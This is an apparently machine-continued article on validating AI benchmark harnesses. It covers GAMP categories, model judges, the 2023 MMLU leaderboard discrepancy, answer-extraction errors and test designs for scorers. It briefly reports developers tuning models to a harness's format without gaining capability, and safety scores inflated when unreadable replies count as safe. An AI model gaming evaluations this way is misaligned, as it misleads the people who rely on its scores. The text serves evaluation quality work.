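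The container needs no extra work because the scripted tests for the other parts run inside it and would probably reveal a library that disturbed the results. The company still has to use the same container for the tests and the final run. Canterbury and Druar recommend keeping an inventory of open-source components and using a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to confirm that nobody has altered a download.

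For the scorer, the choice of replies matters as much as their number. Wakeham compares two testers who must check that laboratory users cannot delete data. A moderately competent tester tries to delete something without permission and confirms that the system logs authorized deletions. A skilled one also asks whether users can log in with a role they don't have, or switch off the log. Besides clearly right and clearly wrong answers, a skilled tester of this scorer would include replies that name the right function with different capitalization, replies that guess by listing three functions, and refusals. If the scorer counts a refusal as a failure to find the flaw, the score reflects the model's willingness as well as its ability, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use that ability.

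The closer the score is to the threshold, the more accurate the scorer has to be. Suppose the final score is 47%. If the scorer missed 6% of correct replies, the true figure would be 50% and the safeguards would be mandatory. A scorer that marks all 200 of the experts' correct replies as correct probably misses fewer than 1.5% of such replies (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is good enough here if the sample resembles the replies in the final run. But with 300 tasks, sampling error is nearly six points either way, so the company should treat 47% as too close to call even with a perfect scorer.

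The notebook can also determine the outcome. Suppose the server stops responding during 24 tasks and the model solves 144 of the others. Its score is 48% if the notebook counts the missing tasks as wrong and 52% if it leaves them out. The company should run the 24 tasks again, but it will do so only if the notebook reports them as missing.

### Defaults and the argument from novelty

McDowall recommends keeping as many default settings as practicable, because every change gives users another chance to get something wrong. This seems sensible, since the supplier has tested the defaults and other customers have used them, unlike a script that a laboratory chemist wrote in a hurry. McDowall also mentions the argument that open-source code can be better than some commercial software because many programmers can review it.

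The argument fails for the harness in the example. Suppose the harness by default cuts off the beginning of any prompt over a certain length. In 45 of the 300 tasks, this removes the part of the file that contains the planted flaw. Without the cut, the model would have solved 27 of these 45 tasks and 162 of all 300, a score of 54%. With it, the model solves 135 and scores 45%, which is below the threshold. A bug in the custom scorer that rejected 27 correct replies would have the same effect, but a company that tested according to category would look much harder for that bug than for the problem with the default.

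Wide use is weak protection against this kind of failure, because users report crashes but have little reason to report a plausible number.

The categories also give a company that works from checklists an incentive to leave bad defaults alone. According to McDowall, a configurable product that runs on the supplier's defaults may count as category 3. If the team raises the length limit to fix the problem, it has configured the harness, which moves the harness to category 4 and calls for more validation work and paperwork.

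Ashworth's account of novelty addresses this problem because it ties trust in a component to use "in similar situations". The harness default may have worked for years on short quiz questions, but it is new to long source files, and an expert who knows both the harness and the tasks would rate it as new for that use. The second edition can therefore accommodate the problem, though the category number does not reveal it. For an evaluation harness, the categories are most useful for finding code that nobody outside the company has tested. The team needs a separate list of every setting that can change a prompt, a reply or a mark, including those left at their defaults. Harness settings have changed reported scores enough to justify the effort.

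### A model judge and ISPE's guide to artificial intelligence

Suppose the team replaces its custom scorer with a model judge, a language model that checks whether each reply identifies the flaw. If the team calls the judge over the internet, the judge is an IT service, which the second edition places in category 1. The team cannot alter the model's internals, which suggests category 3. The team's grading instructions look like configuration, which suggests category 4. But those instructions contain the entire marking rule, as the custom scorer's code did, so category 5 is also reasonable.

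Choosing one of these would not solve the problem. Ashworth explains that ISPE groups components by how complex it is to create them for a specific application. Writing a paragraph of grading instructions is easy, so by that standard the judge belongs near the safe end of the scale. But the judge is very complicated software, and it can grade two nearly identical replies differently even when no line of code is faulty.

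In July 2025, ISPE published a separate 290-page guide to artificial intelligence for use alongside GAMP 5. On its page for the guide, ISPE (2025) describes the approach as suitable for standard and configurable products as well as custom applications, so the old categories remain in use. The additions concern what a company does with an AI component once it has one. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), written by the people who led the work, includes data quality, model testing methods, monitoring with live data, and supplier assessment in its list of topics.

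Two of the leads said in a Bioprocess Online interview, *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, that companies should test a model on independent data and then monitor both its performance and its inputs, since a change in the inputs can make earlier tests irrelevant. For a model judge, this means testing it on replies that nobody used when writing the grading instructions, and checking it again when a new model starts giving much longer answers. The leads also warn that data scientists use "validation data set" for data that helps them choose between versions of a model during development. A judge's good results on such a set therefore do not show that it has been validated in the sense used in computerized system validation.

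The guide also has a scale for how much a company lets an AI component decide, which Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, set out in five stages:

1. The component runs in parallel with the process and has no part in decisions.
2. It supports decisions, but a person decides on every output.
3. It makes decisions under the control of a user, who can correct them.
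4. It makes decisions and alerts a user when an input or output is outside a specified range.
5. It makes decisions, and also controls and corrects itself.

This scale suits a model judge better than the categories do. For the nightly training score, the team could let the judge work at stage 3 or 4. For the safety threshold, the judge could start at stage 1, where experts mark the same replies and the company uses only their marks. If the judge agrees with the experts closely enough, the company could move to stage 2, where an expert confirms or changes each of the judge's marks. Stockton and colleagues describe a similar path for software that extracts details from reports of drug side effects, where a company may loosen human checks on recurring cases after the software has proved reliable.

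Stage 2 works only if the experts keep paying attention. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, list overreliance among the risks of using language models for decisions in drug manufacturing. Stockton and colleagues suggest monitoring how often people change the software's output, but a falling rate may mean either that the software is improving or that the reviewers have stopped checking. The company in the example could find out by slipping in some replies with marks it knows to be wrong and counting how many the experts correct.

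## MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scored by three programs

In 2023, two evaluation programs gave LLaMA-65B, a model Meta had released earlier that year, scores almost 15 percentage points apart on the same questions. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its test set has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Sampling error on a test that long is less than one point either way, so chance could not explain the gap.

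The gap showed up on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce, so they built the leaderboard to test every model on the same questions in the same order. They used an existing open-source program, the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

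LLaMA-65B's MMLU score on the leaderboard was 0.488, far below the figure in Meta's paper. Users asked why in *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, and one of them reproduced Meta's figure with HELM, an evaluation program from Stanford. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs: the January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness, HELM, and the code that MMLU's creators published with the test. It reported the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* HELM gave LLaMA-65B 0.637 and the original code gave it 0.636.

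### Three ways to mark one answer

All three programs sent the model five solved questions, then the real question with its lettered options, then the word "Answer:". The wording differed slightly. Only the original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before each question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in what they did after sending the prompt.

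A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The original code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and checks whether it is the right letter. The January 2023 harness calculated the probability the model gave to each complete answer, the letter plus the text after it.

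A complete answer runs to several tokens, so its probability is a product of many small numbers. Programs add logarithms instead, because such a product can become too small for a computer to store accurately. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the log-likelihood is

ln P(t₁ | prompt) + ln P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each term is zero or negative, and the answer with the total closest to zero counts as the model's choice. EleutherAI describes the sum as roughly the probability that text sampled from the model after this prompt would contain that answer.

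An invented biology question shows how the methods can disagree. The correct answer is A. After "Answer:", the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "Zygote", 0.30 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D. "Zygote" is a stray word taken from Hugging Face's illustration. The full text of answer A has a log-likelihood of −12 over 10 tokens, and that of answer B has −9 over 6 tokens. Answers C and D score lower than both on every measure.

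| Method | Values compared | Answer recorded | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code: four letters | A 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.10, D 0.05 | A | Right |
| HELM: most probable token | "Zygote" 0.40, A 0.30, and the rest | Zygote | Wrong |
| Harness: sum for the full answer | A −12, B −9 | B | Wrong |
| Harness: sum divided by length | A −1.2, B −1.5 | A | Right |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. It loses points under HELM for not replying with a letter, and under the unadjusted sum because answer A is longer and every extra token makes the total more negative. Hugging Face describes dividing by the number of tokens as an optional step that keeps longer answers from gaining an advantage, but the unadjusted sum favors shorter answers.

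*Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that dividing by tokens causes another problem, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model also gives answer A a log-likelihood of −12 but splits it into 7 tokens. Its average is about −1.7, B's is still −1.5, and the program now marks the answer wrong, although both models assign the two answers equal likelihood. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters avoids this. Another option, PMI normalization, subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question, so that a phrase doesn't win merely for being common.

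### How the ranking changed

Hugging Face's figures for all eight models are below. The last column gives the harness score minus the original code's score, in percentage points.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 | −3.1 |
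| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 | +9.6 |

Under the harness, Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, led LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points. It trailed by 6.6 points under HELM and by 7.8 under the original code. A company that used the leaderboard to choose between the two would have chosen Falcon-40B, which ranked third under the other two programs.

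The method lowered one model's score by 15 points and raised another's by nearly 10, so no correction factor could have fixed the ranking. One forum user had argued that the low scores did not matter because every model got the same prompt, so their ranking would hold. That would be true if the method moved all scores by about the same amount.

Guessing at random gives 0.25, and the three weakest models score barely above that when they have to pick a letter. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the EleutherAI harness, describe the same effect in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). On an easy science test, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% when the program compared the answer texts and 26.5% when the model had to choose a letter. After looking at its outputs, they concluded that the model was failing to follow the format. The letter method therefore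 also tests whether a model can connect an answer to its label, which partly explains the pattern. Strong models can do this, and they benefit from the letter method because the length and wording of the options matter much less. In the same paper, Mistral-7B, a stronger model, got 58.6% on MMLU with letters and 48.3% with answer texts.

### The tokenization fault

Some of LLaMA's lost points were due to a defect. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, another discussion on the forum, a user reported that the leaderboard was running an old version of the harness and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. The defect was in how the harness encoded the prompt and the answer that followed it. The user who found the fix could not explain why it affected only LLaMA models.

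A program can easily look up the wrong token for an answer letter. A model receives text as numbered tokens, and a letter with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the letter alone. In Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, D is token 35 and D with a leading space is token 423. A program that looks up the wrong one still gets a real probability, but for a token the model was less likely to write at that point.

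After contributors merged two changes to the harness, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7%, in line with Meta's paper. The forum user credited the tokenization fix with all of the rise, while Hugging Face credited a rewrite that made the harness score MMLU much as the original code does. Neither measured the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Evaluation programs still handle the space before the answer letter differently. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 openly available models on MMLU twice, once reading the probability of the letter alone and once that of the letter with the space. All 15 scored higher with the space, by up to 2.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led with the letter alone, at 82.3% against 81.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, but Qwen led with the space, at 83.2% against 82.6%. On another benchmark, the space raised Qwen's score by more than 11%. The paper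 also found that Lighteval, a later evaluation program from Hugging Face, treats the space differently from one dataset to the next.

### The missing requirement

Verification should catch errors like the tokenization fault. The harness miscalculated the probabilities its design called for, and a test with a LLaMA model and a few independently worked-out answers could have exposed the error.

No such test would have caught the difference in scoring, because each program scored answers as its developers intended. The harness scored full answers. One of its developers explained on the forum that language research more often targeted the content of an answer, whereas MMLU's creators used the letter. HELM took the most probable token, and the original code compared four letters. All three programs could have passed careful testing, and Hugging Face would still have published a ranking that differed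 from those the other two produced.

No document defined "MMLU score" for the leaderboard. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation defines a requirement as any need or expectation for a system, and a specification as a document that states requirements. The FDA says a firm cannot complete validation without an established software requirements specification. Even for software it buys ready-made, the firm should have documented requirements that fully define its own intended use, and something to compare the test results with. The agency's later CSA guidance supplements the 2002 document and supersedes only its Section 6, so this principle still applies to device makers.

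Under that approach, the job would have fallen to Hugging Face, because EleutherAI supplied a general tool and Hugging Face used it to publish scores that readers would compare with those in research papers. A short requirements document for that use might have read as follows. The wording is invented, but each line settles a point that varied between programs or that users raised in the discussions.

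- **Use:** rank openly available models by accuracy on the MMLU test questions, so that readers can compare the scores with published ones.
- **Prompt:** the exact text in an attached file, with five solved questions per subject in a fixed order.
- **Answer:** whichever of the four letters has the highest next-token probability, counting the letter and the space before it as one token.
- **Long prompts:** drop solved questions from the beginning, and never cut the question being asked.
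- **Average:** every question counts equally.
- **Acceptance:** for three models from different developers, the score is within one point of the score from the original code.

The line on long prompts comes from the person who ran MMLU for the LLaMA paper, who warned on the forum that some prompts exceeded the model's length limit and that scores depended on where they were truncated. The line on averaging matters because Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over the 57 subjects instead of over questions changes MMLU results by several points.

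The acceptance line would have helped most. If Hugging Face had run LLaMA-65B through the original code before opening the leaderboard, it would have seen 0.488 from the leaderboard's harness against 0.636 from the original. Staff could have found this gap without suspecting the scoring method or knowing anything about tokens. The check needed only a second program and one well-known model, and users did much the same thing informally within weeks of noticing the problem.

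A requirement of this kind would not have shown that letters are the right thing to score. The harness developer on the forum thought the choice shouldn't matter, and that if it did, this was "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". That objection has some merit. If a model's ranking depends on whether a program scores a letter or a sentence, the test is measuring more than knowledge, and writing the rule down doesn't fix that problem of measurement validity. The written rule does make two scores comparable, and nobody could investigate what MMLU measures while three different quantities shared the name.

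### Who should write the requirement

Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score across the tested models, to bring out as much of their ability as possible. It said this would favor the original code, but its own table puts HELM slightly ahead, at 0.426 against 0.423, so a difference of 0.003 would have decided the choice. The company also worried that limiting the choice to four letters helps weak models too much, and noted that many commercial models do not expose the probabilities the method needs.

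Biderman and colleagues adopt whatever procedure model developers agree on. If there is none, they use a clear official implementation, then the practice of people who evaluate models, and finally their own choice among the common versions. They put developers first because developers rarely change their habits and many will not let outsiders run the models behind their published scores. For MMLU, this order leads to scoring the answer letters. It also gives first say to the companies with the most to gain from a flattering procedure, and a drug regulator would find it odd to set an assay this way.

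A standard can instead rest on experiments. In *OLMES* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues specify every step for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, from the space before each letter to the five solved questions. They argue that a statement such as "model X scores Y" on a benchmark is generally uninterpretable without a standard like this. On another science test, published scores for Mistral-7B had ranged from 54.9% to 60.0%, and OLMES gave it 78.6% because it let the model choose among letters. For programs that compare answer texts, they tested four ways of adjusting MMLU scores for length on 15 models. Dividing by characters worked best for seven models and PMI for eight. They chose characters, though neither method was clearly better, and reported that this scored an average of 0.4 points below the best method for each model.

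In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) test the scoring setups themselves. They check whether a setup's scores rise as a model trains on more data, whether the scores are clearly above random guessing, and whether the ranking of models stays stable from one training checkpoint to the next. Among six small Norwegian models, two reasonable setups gave largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.6. Barring ties, this means the setups disagreed about which model was better in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. Comparing answer texts worked better for small models, and comparing answer letters became competitive as models grew. The right scoring rule therefore depends on which models someone wants to compare, so the line that states the use has to come before the line that states the answer format.

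### The leaderboard and MMLU since 2023

Hugging Face adopted the corrected harness, reran all the models and updated the ranking. It also pinned the harness to one version and named that version publicly so that anyone could repeat a run. This was an improvement, but a user, win7785, reported in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository* that LLaMA-7B scored 0.3563 with the named version, where the leaderboard had shown 0.383. Because the leaderboard stayed on that version while the harness kept changing, scores from newer versions drifted away from the leaderboard's.

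Because the leaderboard's format was fixed, developers could also tune models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some did, even matching the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness, without making the models more capable.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard with a second version that dropped MMLU. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline, some had probably trained on the questions, and reviewers had found mistakes in the answers. MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question and expert review, took its place. The staff spent a couple of weeks checking the scoring code and the models' outputs by hand, wrote a configuration file for each task, and began work on automatic tests to keep results stable. This was much closer to validation than what they had done in 2023.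 The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when burtenshaw announced its retirement in a post on the site. It had evaluated more than 11,000 models by then, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

HELM's method changed as well. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) tested 25 models by having them write out a letter, because some companies' interfaces no longer supplied token probabilities. Extracting answers from written text can also introduce errors. The scores differed from the developers' by up to five points. All eight models available only through a company's interface scored lower than the company had reported, while most of the downloadable ones scored slightly higher. The companies may have used setups that favored their models, or the uniform prompt may have suited some models badly. Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until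 Mai and Liang told it to answer with a single letter.

By February 2026 the best models were scoring above 91% on MMLU, but Hugging Face wrote in *Community Evals* (2026) that papers, model pages and evaluation platforms still reported different results for the same models. A benchmark on its site can now include a file, eval.yaml, that defines how to run the evaluation, which is close to the document that was missing in 2023. Scores submitted for that benchmark have to match the definition. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the site keeps a version history of the submissions. Scores that someone has reproduced can earn a badge. The feature started as a trial with four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. Anyone may submit a score taken from a paper, so the definition constrains a score only if somebody checks the score against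 it.

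## Answer extraction, or the same model outputs scored by different code

When HELM started asking models to write out their MMLU answers, its scores began to depend on answer extraction. Most evaluations now need this step because models reason in prose before they answer. If a score looks wrong, the cause may be the model, the prompt or the extraction code. Several studies in 2026 isolated the effect of the code by scoring the same outputs with different extractors.

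### Scoring one set of replies several ways

In a frozen-output experiment, the team sends every question to the model once, stores the replies in a file, and scores that file with two or more programs. Because the replies don't change, any difference in the score comes from the code. Scoring a thousand stored replies with a search pattern takes only seconds.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, using three answer-extraction rules. The replies were to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems with single-number answers. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash marks and the answer, so one rule took the number after that marker. Another took the last number anywhere in the reply. The third, looser rule looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the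 end, and took the last number only if it found neither.

An invented problem shows how the rules can disagree. A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and has 5 left at closing time, so the baker sold 19.

| Reply | Last number | Number after the marker | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `The answer is 4 × 6 = 24, less the 5 left over. #### 19` | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| `#### The baker sold 19 rolls.` | 19 | Nothing | 19 |
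| `#### 19`, then `There were 5 left out of 24.` | 24 | 19 | 24 |

All three replies are correct, and each rule misreads at least one of them. On the real replies, the last-number rule marked 1,192 answers correct (90.37%), the marker rule 1,159 (87.87%) and the loose rule 720 (54.59%). The loose rule was meant to allow for answers written in different ways, but it often picked up a number from the middle of the arithmetic.

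The experiment proves that the code moved the score by 35.78 points, but not that 90.37% is the right figure. The last-number rule can also give credit by luck, for instance when a reply breaks off at a number that happens to match. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a sample of replies that people have marked. The names of the rules don't help much either. In another chapter, the same model, also limited to 512 tokens per reply, reaches a "strict accuracy" of 92.04%. This is higher than all three of these scores, so the prompt or the rule must have differed.

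Singh (2026) found in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that changing the answer-extraction filter in the EleutherAI harness moved the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, from 0.232 to 0.566 on identical outputs. A strict filter can lower scores this way if it requires a digit directly after the `####` marker. It then finds no answer in `#### $18`, so a model that usually writes the dollar sign loses credit for most of its correct answers about money.

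Singh also counted how many individual questions changed between right and wrong. Switching the filter changed about 1.6 times as many as compressing the model did, averaged over ten compressed versions. This was an exploratory test of one model, so the ratio may not hold for others. The test shows how a company could blame compression for a drop in score that a different filter caused.

### Errors that depend on how a model writes

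The largest gaps come from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on these benchmarks and separated re-scoring, which reuses stored replies, from re-generation, which needs new ones.

One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, comes with a program that computes three scores from the same replies, and its developers did not say which is the official one. Exact match gives credit only if the reply is the correct letter and nothing more. Prefix match gives credit if the reply begins with that letter, and the third method searches the reply with a pattern. Primus-Merged, a model specialized in cybersecurity, scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, because it often gives the right letter and then keeps writing. Some of the other models' scores, in percent,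 were:

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

A buyer who reads the first column would think Qwen3.6 far better than Llama-3.3, but in the second column they are less than a point apart. The effect varied widely by model, and the median gap was only 1.3 points across the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction rule. A developer who tried the program on GPT-5.4 alone would have seen a half-point difference and had little reason to look further.

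These errors depend on a model's writing style, so they do not average out. Adding questions reduces a score's sampling error, but a scorer that misreads long replies will misread them on the new questions too.

Two teams found such errors in their own work. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. Their prompt told the model to finish with a line giving the letter of its answer, but their scorer searched the whole reply and took the last option mentioned. A model that stated its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong could be graded on an option it had rejected. The error lowered the scores of wordy models but not terse ones, and on one set of questions it favored the newly trained model by 29.8 points. The researchers believed this result and wrote it up before they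 found the cause. The advantage disappeared when they changed the scorer to read the requested line first.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop around a model that works as an agent. In a side comparison of commercial agent frameworks, models running in CrewAI seemed to beat the same models in OpenAI's Agents SDK by 48 points on multiple-choice questions about AI. Replies under CrewAI averaged one character, while those under the Agents SDK averaged 765 and often began with words such as "I can determine that". The scorer's fallback pattern accepted any capital letter standing alone, so it recorded the answer in those replies as I.

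After Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points. The single pattern had introduced errors of 32 to 41 points. The repaired pattern can still mistake the word "A" for an answer. This scorer did not affect the study's main results, which came from an earlier extractor that accepted only letters that were valid options for the question. Gringras left that check out of the later scorer, which was written more hurriedly.

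Gringras found the fault by reading replies next to their scores. A specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, did not expose it.

### Replies the scorer cannot read

How a harness scores replies from which it can't extract an answer can matter more than the extraction pattern. In one CTI-Bench task, a model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the underlying type of weakness. The scorer could extract answers from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were right. The benchmark excludes unreadable replies from the calculation, which gives a score of 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the model with a standardized prompt and used another model to extract the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so both earlier scores were far from a fair estimate.

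On a task in AthenaBench, another of the audited benchmarks, the released program also dropped replies it could not parse, which raised the scores of nine of the ten models. Giving those replies the worst possible mark instead lowered the nine scores by a median of 55.9 points.

A harness can avoid most of the confusion by reporting how many replies were right, wrong and unreadable. Readers can then work out the range that must contain the true score, assuming the right and wrong marks are correct. In the earlier example of 700 right, 250 wrong and 50 unreadable replies, the range is 70% to 75%. For Gemma-4 it is 0.2% to 100%, so the run measured almost nothing.

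The headline score should depend on the intended use. Leaving out unreadable replies favors a model that rambles on the hard questions and answers the easy ones. Counting them as wrong penalizes a model for its formatting, which is fair if the score is meant to predict how the model will work in a product that needs a fixed format. Clinical trials face the same choice when patients drop out, and researchers often report both analyses. Gringras also reported both. Gemini 3 Pro was 1.6 points less safe in one scaffold than without it when unreadable replies counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points safer when they were left out.

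In a safety test, the convention can also make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment in the same study, the extractor failed on 10 of 2,200 multiple-choice replies. Five of the ten came from a test of whether models flatter the user's opinions. The scorer recorded all five as safe, although an unreadable reply is no evidence that a model is safe. Five replies hardly affect the result.

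An evaluation harness should count missing replies separately, because failed requests can otherwise make a model look weak. SecEval, a benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, limited replies to five tokens, but the service through which the auditors ran GPT-5.4 refused any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The program stored the error messages as replies, the extractor found stray letters from A to D in them, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

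### When the prompt changes the replies

An extractor cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. Another of Verma's experiments kept the extraction rules the same and changed only the maximum reply length. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every reply, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

The wording of a prompt can also distort scores. CyberMetric, another cybersecurity benchmark, tells models to reply "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%, while the median among models that followed the instruction was 91.9%. Berriche and colleagues searched the rejected replies for answers and found none, so they had to remove the placeholder and run the model again.

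Extraction errors and prompt effects are easy to confuse, because changing a prompt often changes both what a model writes and how easily the code can read it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 newly trained models had lost about 3.0 points on commonsense questions, which looked like forgetting. When they asked 300 of the same questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, so the models had apparently kept the ability. The comparison does not show how much of the change came from shorter replies and how much from replies the scorer could hardly misread.

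Gringras asked five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of replies that resisted flattery rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Extraction code scored the replies to questions with options, and a model judge scored the rest. Gringras acknowledges that the gaps therefore combine a change in behavior with a change of scorer.

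Marking replies by hand can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the extraction code. Suppose a model scores 60% with a free-form prompt and 74% with a letter-only prompt, a gap of 14 points. People then mark the same stored replies and get 72% and 75%. The prompt accounts for only 3 points of the gap, and the other 11 arise because the code misread far more of the free-form replies. Marking a random sample from each set would usually be enough.

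Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried a simpler approach and compared only replies that contained the requested answer line. On mathematics, one of their models had scored 83.3% across all replies, against 92.9% for the original. Among replies with the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from formatting, though the comparison may make the new model look better than it is if it tended to omit the line on harder questions.

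### A scripted test for a number extractor

A scripted test can catch many of these faults before any model runs. The tester first needs to know the extractor's intended use. In this example, the extractor is meant to read the final answer to an English word problem when the prompt has told the model to finish with `####` and a number, so that the score reflects arithmetic and not formatting.

The specification follows from that use. The extractor takes the number after the last marker. If the reply has no marker, it takes the last number in the reply and flags the reply so the harness can report how often this happened. It returns "no answer" if the reply is empty, ambiguous or cut off by the length limit. All the replies below are invented, though several reproduce faults from the studies above.

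| Reply | Expected result | Fault the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | 18 | Basic failure |
| `#### $18` | 18 | Currency sign blocks the match |
| `#### 18.00` | 18 | Equal numbers treated as different |
| `#### 1,800` | 1800 | Number cut at the comma |
| `#### -7` | −7 | Minus sign lost |
| `#### 18 dollars` | 18 | Unit blocks the match |
| `The answer is 9 × 2. #### 18` | 18 | Number taken from the working |
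| `#### 18`, then `That leaves 7 eggs.` | 18 | Number taken from a later remark |
| `#### 18`, then `I forgot the tax. #### 20` | 20 | Correction ignored |
| `#### 18 or 20` | No answer | Credit for guessing twice |
| `She earns 18 dollars.` | 18, flagged | Correct answer lost for lack of a marker |
| `She sells 9 eggs at 2`, cut off at the limit | No answer | Unfinished working read as an answer |
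| An empty reply | No answer | Program crashes or skips the question |
| `HTTP 400: expected a value >= 16` | Not run | Error message scored as a reply |

Some of these expected results are judgment calls. Another team might give credit for "18 or 20" when the reference answer is 18, or refuse to extract an answer from a reply without a marker because its product needs one. The sheet makes the team take these decisions before it knows which model they help. The extractor can pass the last three rows only if the harness reports whether a reply ended normally, hit the limit or never arrived.

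The sheet covers only the cases its author thought of, and an English-speaking tester could write fifty rows without including Greek number formats. In Greek, as in much of Europe, a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks the decimal, the reverse of English usage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scorer read 114.200 as 114.2 and 3,5 as 35. One of their models had written six answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the scorer marked five of them wrong although they were right. The effect was small, 5 answers out of 1,100, but it penalized the models for writing correct Greek. For use in Greek, the sheet would need a row for `#### 114.200` with an expected result of 114200, and one for `#### 3,5` with 3.5.

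For that reason, the sheet should also include real, hand-marked replies from every model in the comparison. A new model may write in a way that no earlier model did.

### Metamorphic and differential tests

Marking replies by hand is slow, and two other methods from software testing can do without it. Metamorphic testing makes a change to the input whose effect on the result is known in advance, then checks that the result moves that way. The tester does not need to know the correct mark for any single reply. For a scorer, the input is a file of stored replies, and useful changes include these:

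- Put "I can determine the answer from the question" in front of every reply. The score must stay the same.
- After every reply, add a sentence explaining why another option is wrong. The score must stay the same.
- In every reply that the scorer marked as right, replace the final answer with a wrong one. The score must fall to zero.
- Replace some of the wrong replies with blanks. The score must not rise.

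The last of these shows the rule behind Gemma-4's 100.0%. The run with 50 unreadable replies scores 73.7% when the harness drops them. Blanking the 250 wrong replies as well raises the score to 100%, although the model has answered no more questions correctly, and a sensible measure of ability should not allow that.

Differential testing gives the same input to two independently written programs and treats every disagreement as a possible fault. A person reads only the replies where the programs disagree. In Verma's experiment, the last-number rule and the loose rule must have disagreed on at least 472 replies, and reading ten of them would probably have shown the loose rule picking up arithmetic. The last-number and marker rules gave counts of correct answers that differed by 33. If they disagreed on only a few more replies than that, one person could read them all in about an hour.

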